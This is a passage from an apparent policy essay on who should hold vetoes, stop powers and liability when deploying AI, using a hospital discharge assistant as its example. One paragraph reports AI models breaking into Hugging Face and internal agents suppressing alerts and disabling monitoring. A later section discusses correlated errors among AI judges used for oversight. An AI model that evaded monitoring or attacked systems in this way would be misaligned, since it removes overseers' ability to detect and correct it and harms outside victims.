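The adapting developer can also ask for more time. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. Anthropic still offers the retired Claude Opus 3 on request but has not committed to doing the same for every model. The order should require the developer to pay for any gap it could have predicted from a published retirement date. The order offers little protection against a sudden withdrawal like the one that followed the export controls in June.

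### Who can stop the assistant

| Who | What they can stop | On what evidence | Who must review it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doctor | Their own use of the drafts | Any doubt | Nobody |
| Senior doctor on a ward | Use on that ward | One serious error that may recur | Clinical safety officer, within 24 hours |
| Clinical safety officer or security officer | Use throughout the group | A serious error that reached a patient, a bad weekly sample or a suspected break-in | Medical director, within 72 hours |
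| Developer | The faulty version, for all its clients | A fault or misuse that could cause serious harm | Developer's chief executive, with written reasons the same day |

A regulator may have its own powers in addition to these. Within the hospital, only the medical director can restart the assistant, whether on a ward or across the group. The director should decide within the review period and give reasons, so that a temporary stop doesn't become permanent through neglect.

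The hospital has to define a "bad weekly sample" in advance. If doctors grade 100 drafts a week, the threshold could be four serious errors. An assistant that makes serious errors in 1% of drafts would reach it by chance about once a year. If the rate rose to 5%, the chance of reaching the threshold in the first week would be about 74%. At 3%, the chance in any one week would be only 35%, so the hospital should also add up results over several weeks.

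More people can safely hold the power to stop an assistant than the power to approve it. Each extra person who can approve a version alone makes a wrong approval more likely, while each extra person who can stop the assistant makes it more likely that someone will act on a dangerous fault. Suppose five people can each approve a version alone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad one. A bad version would then get through about 41% of the time. If the same five can each stop the assistant, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous fault in use, the chance that at least one stops it is about 97%. Both figures assume that the five judge independently, which is only partly true of colleagues.

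If writing a summary by hand takes ten minutes longer, the group's doctors lose about 92 hours for each day the assistant is stopped by mistake. But they can restart it the next morning, whereas nobody can undo an injury from a wrong dose. The argument is weaker for a system that people can't easily do without, such as one that sorts emergency calls. For such a system, the client should let fewer people stop the whole system, or give them a tested manual procedure to switch to.

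The first person to notice a fault may also have had no part in the approval. KQED reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A client therefore shouldn't rely on the developer's monitoring alone. The hospital should give family doctors and patients a phone number for someone who can stop the assistant.

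### Indemnities and caps

Contracts usually divide the cost of harm through *indemnities*, which are promises by one party to cover certain losses of the other, and *caps*, which limit how much that party has to pay. The client may get very little. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses of its AI agent.

Suppose the adapting developer caps its liability at the yearly fee of €600,000, and a court orders the hospital to pay €2 million to a patient injured by a wrong dose. Even if the developer was entirely at fault, the hospital can recover only €600,000 from it and loses €1.4 million. The hospital should ask for a separate, higher cap for injuries to patients and check that the developer's insurance covers that amount, because a small company might go bankrupt before it could pay €2 million itself.

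The indemnity should cover harm caused by changes the developer made without notice. The developer can reasonably exclude harm from uses the order forbids.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. The European Union's new directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, though the person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers products placed on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous directive, so an original developer whose model was on sale before that date might argue that the old rules still apply to it.

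The directive counts software as a product. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, says that this includes software supplied as a service, and that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer (EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). It also says that information is not a product. A developer might argue that a discharge summary is only information, but the patient could reply, with what seems the stronger argument, that the defect lies in the software that wrote it.

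Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and some damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover the hospital's own financial losses.

If the discharge assistant injured a patient in an EU country, liability under the directive would look roughly like this:

| Party | Liable to the patient under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Adapting developer | Yes, if the assistant was defective, even if the fault came from the underlying model |
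| Original developer | Yes, if its model was defective and made the assistant defective |
| Hospital that uses the assistant as delivered | No, but national negligence law may apply |
| Hospital that substantially modifies the assistant without the developer's consent, or builds its own | Yes, as a manufacturer |

If both developers are liable, the patient can claim the whole sum from either. The one that pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, so a developer that builds on such a model may have nobody to recover from.

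A doctor's failure to catch a wrong dose does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, because a third party's mistake doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability. The developer may still use the requirement that a doctor check every draft to argue that the assistant was not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the instructions and the foreseeable use. The developer would point to the instruction to check, and the patient's lawyer would point out that tired doctors predictably sign without reading. The hospital's 1% limit doesn't settle whether the assistant was defective, because the patient never agreed to it.

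Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the defendant doesn't. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and can't sue more than ten years after the product came onto the market. The ten years start again after a substantial modification. The parties should therefore keep test results and version records for at least ten years.

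### Does approval protect the developer?

Approval by a client or a regulator does not protect the developer from an injured person's claim under the directive, because approval is not among the defences the directive lists. The closest defence covers defects caused by complying with legal requirements, but a certificate doesn't require a developer to leave a fault in its product.

A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence. An evaluator's report describing the defect would make the defence very hard to use. Avoiding tests wouldn't help the developer, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered.

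Approval can still serve as evidence, because courts consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. They presume that a product was defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm, but they do not presume that it was sound if it met every requirement.

US law gives the makers of some approved products much stronger protection from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval under the strictest procedure for medical devices blocks many claims under state law. Most medical software takes the easier equivalence route, which generally gives no such protection.

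Acceptance affects claims between the client and the developer. Depending on the contract and the country's law, a hospital that accepts a fault it knows about may lose the right to complain about it later. The order should say that acceptance doesn't waive claims for faults that the agreed test could not reveal.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The new directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons and exempts a manufacturer that never put the product on the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions under test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about responsibility for harm during testing, after the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Members of the European Parliament are split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies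 clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

California is trying to close a similar gap with older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and *public nuisance*, which is conduct that endangers the public. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from them, the Associated Press reports.

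The complaint's central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators the details.

According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the incident. The first point helps OpenAI if it means that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents, but it also implies that OpenAI could have expected the problem.

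Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as a sign that the company understood the danger, and calls its promises of monitoring and secure test environments misleading. If this argument succeeds, a company's voluntary safety policy could become enforceable in practice, because breaking it would be evidence of deception. Developers might respond by promising less, though a court could discourage this by also treating silence about a known danger as misleading.

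The case is a good test of whether a developer is liable for harm its models cause before release. It won't settle how a client's approval affects that liability, because no client had accepted these models. Florida's suit of June 2026 is closer to the hospital's situation, since it concerns a released product, ChatGPT, and includes claims of negligence and strict liability (PPC Land (2026)). But ordinary ChatGPT users don't run an eight-week test or sign an acceptance, so a Florida ruling may leave open how much of the cost of harm a developer can pass to a client that did both.

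## How to divide the vetoes

A veto can prevent an injury to a patient, whereas a court can make someone pay for it only afterwards. But a veto can also keep a useful system from people who need it. In the hospital example, two developers, several hospital officers, an evaluator and a regulator could each reasonably claim a veto.

### Five tests for a veto

A party's claim to a veto depends on whether it has the relevant knowledge, whether it can correct the fault, and whether its incentives distort its choice. It also depends on whether the party or the people it represents would bear the harm, and whether others can require it to give reasons and decide by a deadline. Some of these criteria are more useful than others for deciding who should have a veto.

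A party that doesn't understand a risk will object at random or repeat someone else's objection. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues similarly that putting all the legal duties on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. But a veto can also help a party get knowledge. The hospital knows little about how the original developer trained the model, and it is more likely to get an explanation if it can refuse the product. A party should therefore qualify for a veto if it can obtain the evidence and understand it.

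The test of who bears the harm favours giving the hospital a veto over the risk of wrong doses, because it represents the patients, if imperfectly. For cyberattacks, it favours a public authority, because the victims may have no contract with anyone involved. But patients also lose if a good assistant is never deployed. A party that suffers from mistakes but gains nothing from success will refuse too often, so a veto is safest with someone who represents the people exposed to both kinds of loss.

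The blog post *Responsibility follows control* argues that whoever controlled the relevant choice should be responsible for the harm. That rule is sensible for deciding who must repair a fault, but poor for assigning vetoes. The adapting developer can repair the assistant without a veto, while the hospital can't repair it and can protect its patients only by refusing it. The ability to correct a fault should therefore determine who must answer an objection, but it has little bearing on who may raise one.

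No party has perfect incentives, so the division of vetoes should account for whether each party favors approving or blocking releases. A developer that earns money from a release will rarely veto it without good reason, so giving it a veto does little harm, but it shouldn't be able to approve a dangerous release alone. A regulator that gets more blame for disasters than for delays should have a deadline and be required to explain its decisions.

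Any party can meet the last test if a contract or law requires it to. Giving reasons and meeting deadlines should therefore be conditions of any veto, regardless of who holds it.

| Party | What it knows best | Whose losses it represents | Which way it leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The model's training and abilities | Its owners' | Release |
| Adapting developer | How the assistant uses the model | Its owners' | Release |
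| Hospital | Its patients, records and doctors | Its patients' | Release, once it has announced a date |
| Evaluator | The results of its own tests | Nobody's directly | Depends on who pays and who grants access |
| Regulator | Incidents and threats across many companies | Those of people outside the contract | Refusal, unless the government wants the release |

The evaluator has the weakest claim to a general veto. It may know more than anyone about one risk, but it doesn't represent the people who lose from either kind of mistake.

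### What happens when vetoes combine

Suppose three reviewers judge each model independently. Each misses 30% of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10% of sound ones.

| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Sound models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three can veto | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 65.7% | 0.1% |
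| Any one can veto, but all rely on the same developer report and err together | 30% | 10% |

If any one reviewer can veto, an unsafe model passes only when all three miss it, which happens in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. The reviewers block a sound model in 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of cases. If two must object, an unsafe model passes when at least two reviewers miss it, which happens in 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%, of cases. Two or more reviewers wrongly block a sound model in 2.8% of cases, by the same formula with 10% in place of 30%.

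The better rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If 10 of every 100 models are unsafe, letting one reviewer veto a model, instead of requiring two, stops about two more unsafe models and blocks about 22 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 12 times as much damage as blocking a sound one. It probably does for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but probably not for a tool that drafts meeting notes. Blocking also does less damage if the developer can resubmit with better evidence a month later.

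Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares a *hierarchy*, in which a project needs approval at two levels, with a *polyarchy*, in which either of two reviewers can approve it. The hierarchy rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. With reviewers like those above, 9% of unsafe models would get through the hierarchy and 51% through the polyarchy. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extend the analysis to committees and work out how many members should have to agree. That number depends on circumstances such as the cost of each extra evaluation.

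The most important row in practice is the one in which all three reviewers rely on the developer's report. If the report leaves out a fault, three reviewers give no more protection than one. Even occasional reliance on the same report greatly weakens the protection. Suppose the reviewers' errors coincide on one model in five and are independent on the other four. About 8.2% of unsafe models would then pass, three times as many as with full independence, and the reviewers would still block 23.7% of sound ones.

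Comparing the reviewers two at a time may not show how often all three miss the same unsafe model. If each reviewer misses 30% of unsafe models and each pair jointly misses 9%, as independent reviewers would, all three together could still miss anywhere from none to 9%. A client can learn more by planting known faults and counting how many all three reviewers miss.

Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, and that this is more common among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges from seven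 model families counted as only about two independent votes. The analysis used a standard formula in which *n* judges with average correlation ρ count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) votes. By that formula, nine judges count as two votes when their average correlation is about 0.44.

Using judges from different companies only partly keeps them from making the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied 15 open models from five families and found that mixing families makes errors less correlated but leaves a shared blind spot.

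Every holder of a veto needs some evidence that the developer did not supply. The hospital has its sealed records, the evaluator has its own tests, and a regulator may have confidential reports about attackers. If three hospital officers all read the supplier's safety case, the hospital would do better to have one of them test the assistant instead.

### The bargain between the two developers

The arithmetic above treats the quality of a model as fixed, but developers may invest more or less in safety depending on who can refuse the result. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, analyse the two companies behind an adapted model. The *generalist* makes the general-purpose model and the *specialist* adapts it. In the simplest version of the game, they move in this order:

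1. They agree on the generalist's share of the revenue, δ.
2. The generalist brings the model to performance level α₀, at a cost of c₀α₀².
3. The specialist raises the performance to α₁, at a cost of c₁(α₁ − α₀)².

The revenue equals the final performance, α₁. If the generalist takes 80% of the revenue and builds the model to a performance of 21, and the specialist improves it to 25, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs. If they can't agree on a share, neither earns anything.

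Each company invests until a further improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The generalist therefore invests δ/(2c₀) and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁). A company that took all the revenue would leave the other with no reason to improve the product. If the specialist's costs are half the generalist's, even a generalist that could set the split would take only two thirds of the revenue.

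Laufer and colleagues find that a specialist can win a share because it can walk away. An adapting developer's right to refuse can therefore improve its terms even if it never uses that right. With several specialists, some improve the language model, some sell it unchanged and some stay out. The analysis doesn't include a client that tests the product, so it doesn't directly address the hospital's veto.

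### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a regulator, which moves first by setting a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both. The companies then bargain over revenue, the generalist invests, and the specialist either brings the product up to the required level or abandons it. In the simple version, revenue rises with safety, and safety replaces performance in the cost formulas.

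The table applies their formulas to a case in which both cost factors are 1, revenue equals the final safety level, and the companies split that revenue equally.

| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

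A rule that requires the specialist to reach 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule, when it would have reached 0.50. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it can stop investing in safety and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit.

The loss is only 0.01 here, but a lower minimum can cause a larger one. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist prefers to keep investing. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit under the 0.49 rule, the generalist gets 88% of the revenue, the specialist only breaks even, and the final safety level is again 0.49.

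Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost formulas, some weak minimum for the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies get part of the revenue. They also ran 49,686 simulations in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist backfired in these simulations too.

Requirements for both companies can make both better off, as in the table's last row. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this. Once the generalist had invested 0.50, the specialist could add only 0.25 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.250. That would leave the generalist with 0.125, less than it earns with no rule, so it wouldn't invest 0.50 in the first place. A rule that binds both companies removes the specialist's temptation to add less.

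The result depends on the strong assumptions that each company knows the other's costs and foresees its response, that a single number describes safety, that buyers pay more for a safer product, and that penalties always prevent violations. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should choose audits, liability or some other instrument. It identifies a danger to look for, but not how often it occurs.

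Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more reassuring result with an economic model of one AI provider and several companies that use its AI model. The provider invests in safety and negotiates its fees, and then the companies make their own safety investments and compete for customers. Setting a minimum safety level for these companies never reduces investment by either side in this economic model. Tsoy attributes the difference in results to the simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining in the paper where such a minimum backfires.

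It may also matter whether the parties agree on payment before or after the investment. In the backfiring model, the generalist secures its share before it invests, while the provider in Tsoy's model negotiates its fees afterwards and can charge more for a safer model. An adapting developer could therefore agree on a price only after it has seen the underlying model's test results.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. Tsoy still finds that the provider may invest too little in safety, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer language model. In both models, suitable minimum standards for the upstream company can raise safety. These findings are a moderately good reason not to rely only on the client's veto.

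The hospital's 1% limit applies to the adapting developer but not the original one. The hospital could also require the underlying model to pass a test for omitted allergies before adaptation begins. One hospital's requirement probably won't change how a large laboratory trains its models, but the same requirement from many hospitals might.

### Letting one party decide

If the *developer decides alone*, the people who know the model best can release it quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad decision. This is good enough for a cheap drafting tool whose users can see its mistakes and switch to a competitor. It is much less suitable when mistakes harm people who never chose the product. The developer's reviewers also tend to use the same evidence, and executives can overrule them, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update.

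When the *client decides alone*, the person deciding knows the patients, the staff and the other software. Razis argues that neither a developer's assessment nor a client's can substitute for the other. But a client's refusal affects only that client. If a hospital rejects a model because it helps hackers, that doesn't stop hackers from renting it. Clients also repeat each other's work. If 100 hospital groups each spend 166 doctor-hours grading the same assistant, that's 16,600 hours, and many of them will find the same faults.

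The best argument for having a regulator license models is that some of the people a model could harm have no one else to represent them. A licence also binds competitors, so a careful developer doesn't lose business to a careless one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei argued for mandatory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

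Those limits would spare small companies but would also exempt a dangerous model that someone trained cheaply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under a different proposal, from OpenAI, an evaluator would examine models but couldn't block deployment.

US lawmakers have considered several versions of a government veto:

- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that they were still debating how much power the government should have.
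- A bill in the House would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). This is a power to suspend, so developers wouldn't have to wait for permission.
- The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit even to work on "advanced" AI, and a new department would decide what counts as advanced, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

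Perhaps none of these will pass soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The strongest objection to licensing is that one office can be wrong, slow or hostile to a particular company, and its mistake affects every client at once. The more discretion the office has, the harder it is to tell error, delay and hostility apart. A right of appeal helps, but a court can review a decision properly only if the law specifies what the office had to prove. A licensing office would also know little about an individual hospital's wards, so its approval couldn't replace the hospital's test.

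*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses two lighter forms of regulation: registration of the most advanced models, and *regulatory markets*, in which government-licensed private bodies compete to regulate companies. With registration, a government would at least know which models exist before deciding whether it needs a veto. Competing regulators might develop better tests, but developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator.

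### A joint board or separate vetoes

A *joint board* lets people who know the model talk to people who know how it is used. The hospital's pharmacist might mention that the record often lists a drug twice, and the developer's engineer might then realise why the assistant doubles the dose. Separate reviewers who exchange only written reports could easily miss the connection.

But members who discuss the same documents may come to share the same mistakes, so a board of six can be little better than one reviewer. The developer and the client both usually want the project to succeed, and outsiders have no seat. A board can also only refuse cases it receives, which was the weakness of the board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. A board therefore seems better suited to finding and solving problems than to holding the only veto.

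With *separate vetoes by subject*, each party can refuse for reasons within its own area:

- The developer can refuse release because of the model's hazards.
- The client can refuse deployment because of risks in its own setting.
- The regulator can refuse because of harm to outsiders, within a deadline and subject to appeal.
- The evaluator can't refuse, but the developer or client must answer its findings publicly.

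This arrangement fits the tests of knowledge and harm better than the other four. It also makes refusals easier to challenge. For example, a regulator couldn't block the assistant because it dislikes the hospital's choice of supplier, and the hospital could keep a model off its wards without proving that the model is dangerous everywhere.

The main objection to dividing the subjects is that several people no longer check the same thing. Suppose every unsafe model has a fault in just one of three subjects, only one reviewer checks each subject, and the reviewers are no better than those in the earlier table. About 24% of unsafe models would pass, because the responsible reviewer misses 30% and the other two block a few of those by accident. This is much worse than when all three reviewers check everything, and they would still block 27.1% of sound models.

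Separate vetoes are worthwhile only if people judge their own subject much better. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of the faults in their own area and wrongly blocks 3% of sound models, together they pass 9.4% of unsafe models and block 8.7% of sound ones. Both rates are lower than one general reviewer's. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* assumes that people judge equally well in every organisation it compares, so its results don't settle a choice that depends on differences in expertise.

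An evaluator who works across all the subjects can restore some of the lost protection. Suppose the evaluator finds 70% of the faults that get past the vetoes, and a published finding changes the decision half the time. The share of unsafe models that pass would then fall from 9.4% to about 6.1%. The duty to answer publicly can therefore help a lot even without a veto, provided the answer comes before release.

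It can also be unclear which subject a problem falls under. If the assistant invents an appointment only when the hospital's record has an empty field, the fault could lie with the model or the setting. Either party should be able to object in such cases, since otherwise each could leave it to the other. A developer's moral objection to a lawful use, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, belongs in the contract's list of excluded uses because it isn't about a hazard of the model.

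If the regulator hasn't decided by its deadline, the release should normally go ahead, because otherwise a slow regulator could block a model without ever giving a reason. The countdown should pause while the developer withholds evidence. For the most dangerous models, the law could also let a court grant one extension.

Separate vetoes seem the best of the five for powerful models and for systems like the discharge assistant. But the argument for them is mostly theoretical, and they would be excessive for a tool whose mistakes are obvious and do little harm.

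### The hospital's decision table

The table applies separate vetoes to the discharge assistant. The hospital could include most of the table in its order, but the row on the underlying model depends on the original developer's rules and the law.

| Step | Proposes | Advises | Can veto | Can override a veto | Can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Hospital's project manager | Ward doctors, chief pharmacist, clinical safety officer | Medical director; adapting developer's chief executive | Nobody | Either of them, until both have signed |
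| Release of the underlying model | Original developer's product team | Its safety staff; outside evaluators | Its executives or board committee, for the model's hazards; a regulator, for harm to outsiders, if the law allows | A court, if the regulator refused | Original developer; a regulator with emergency powers |
| Release of the assistant | Adapting developer's project lead | Its safety staff; evaluator | Adapting developer's chief executive | Nobody | Adapting developer's chief executive |
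| Acceptance | Hospital's project manager | Evaluator, clinical safety officer, security officer | Medical director | Nobody | Medical director, if the version on trial changes |
| Going live | Hospital's service manager | Ward doctors, clinical safety officer | Medical director, for risk to patients; security officer, for security | Hospital's chief executive, for security objections only | Clinical safety officer or security officer |
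| Daily use | Medical director, for any restart | Family doctors and patients, by reporting faults | Security officer, if a break-in caused the stop | Hospital's chief executive, for security objections only | Any doctor, for their own use; senior doctor, for the ward; safety or security officer, for the group; developer, for a faulty version |
| New version | Adapting developer | Clinical safety officer; evaluator, if the underlying model is new | Medical director; security officer | Hospital's chief executive, for security objections only | The same people as in daily use |

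The chief executive can override the security officer's refusal, because the officer may be too cautious. The chief executive should put the override and the reasons for it in writing and send them to the hospital's board the same day. Nobody can override the medical director's refusal, because an override would force the person who answers for patients' safety to accept a risk they have rejected.

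The assistant's own rows include no regulator because it is probably not a medical device. A version that suggested doses might need one.

The order also needs a rule for *deadlock*, when one party refuses and another won't make the change that would satisfy it:

1. Within five working days, the objector states in writing what the fault is, what the evidence is and what would lift the objection. An objection outside the objector's subject lapses.
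2. The party that can correct the fault replies within ten working days with a fix and a date, or with reasons for refusing.
3. If they disagree about a fact, the evaluator tests it on new records. Both sides agree on the method beforehand and accept the result.
4. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the two chief executives meet once to look for a compromise. They can't waive the limit on serious errors.
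5. If there is no agreement 60 days after the objection, nothing new goes into use. Doctors keep the last approved version, or write the summaries themselves if there isn't one or someone has suspended it.

These periods don't extend the final date in the order, so either side can still leave after 31 March 2028. By default, nothing changes, which is safe only because the doctors can manage without the assistant.

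The requirement to name a fault also makes it harder to use a veto as a bargaining tool. A hospital short of money might delay acceptance to put off payment, and a developer might hold back a finished correction until the hospital pays more. Either could still invent a technical reason, but the evaluator could test it.

Suppose a new version invents a follow-up appointment in six of 300 drafts. The developer blames empty fields in the hospital's records, and the hospital blames the model. The medical director can refuse the version whatever the cause, because patients would still get false appointments. To find out who should fix the problem, the evaluator runs the 300 records again with the empty fields filled in, and also runs 300 new records. If the invented appointments disappear only when the fields are full, the hospital can correct its records or pay the developer to make the assistant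 handle the gaps. Until the problem is fixed, the doctors keep using the old version.
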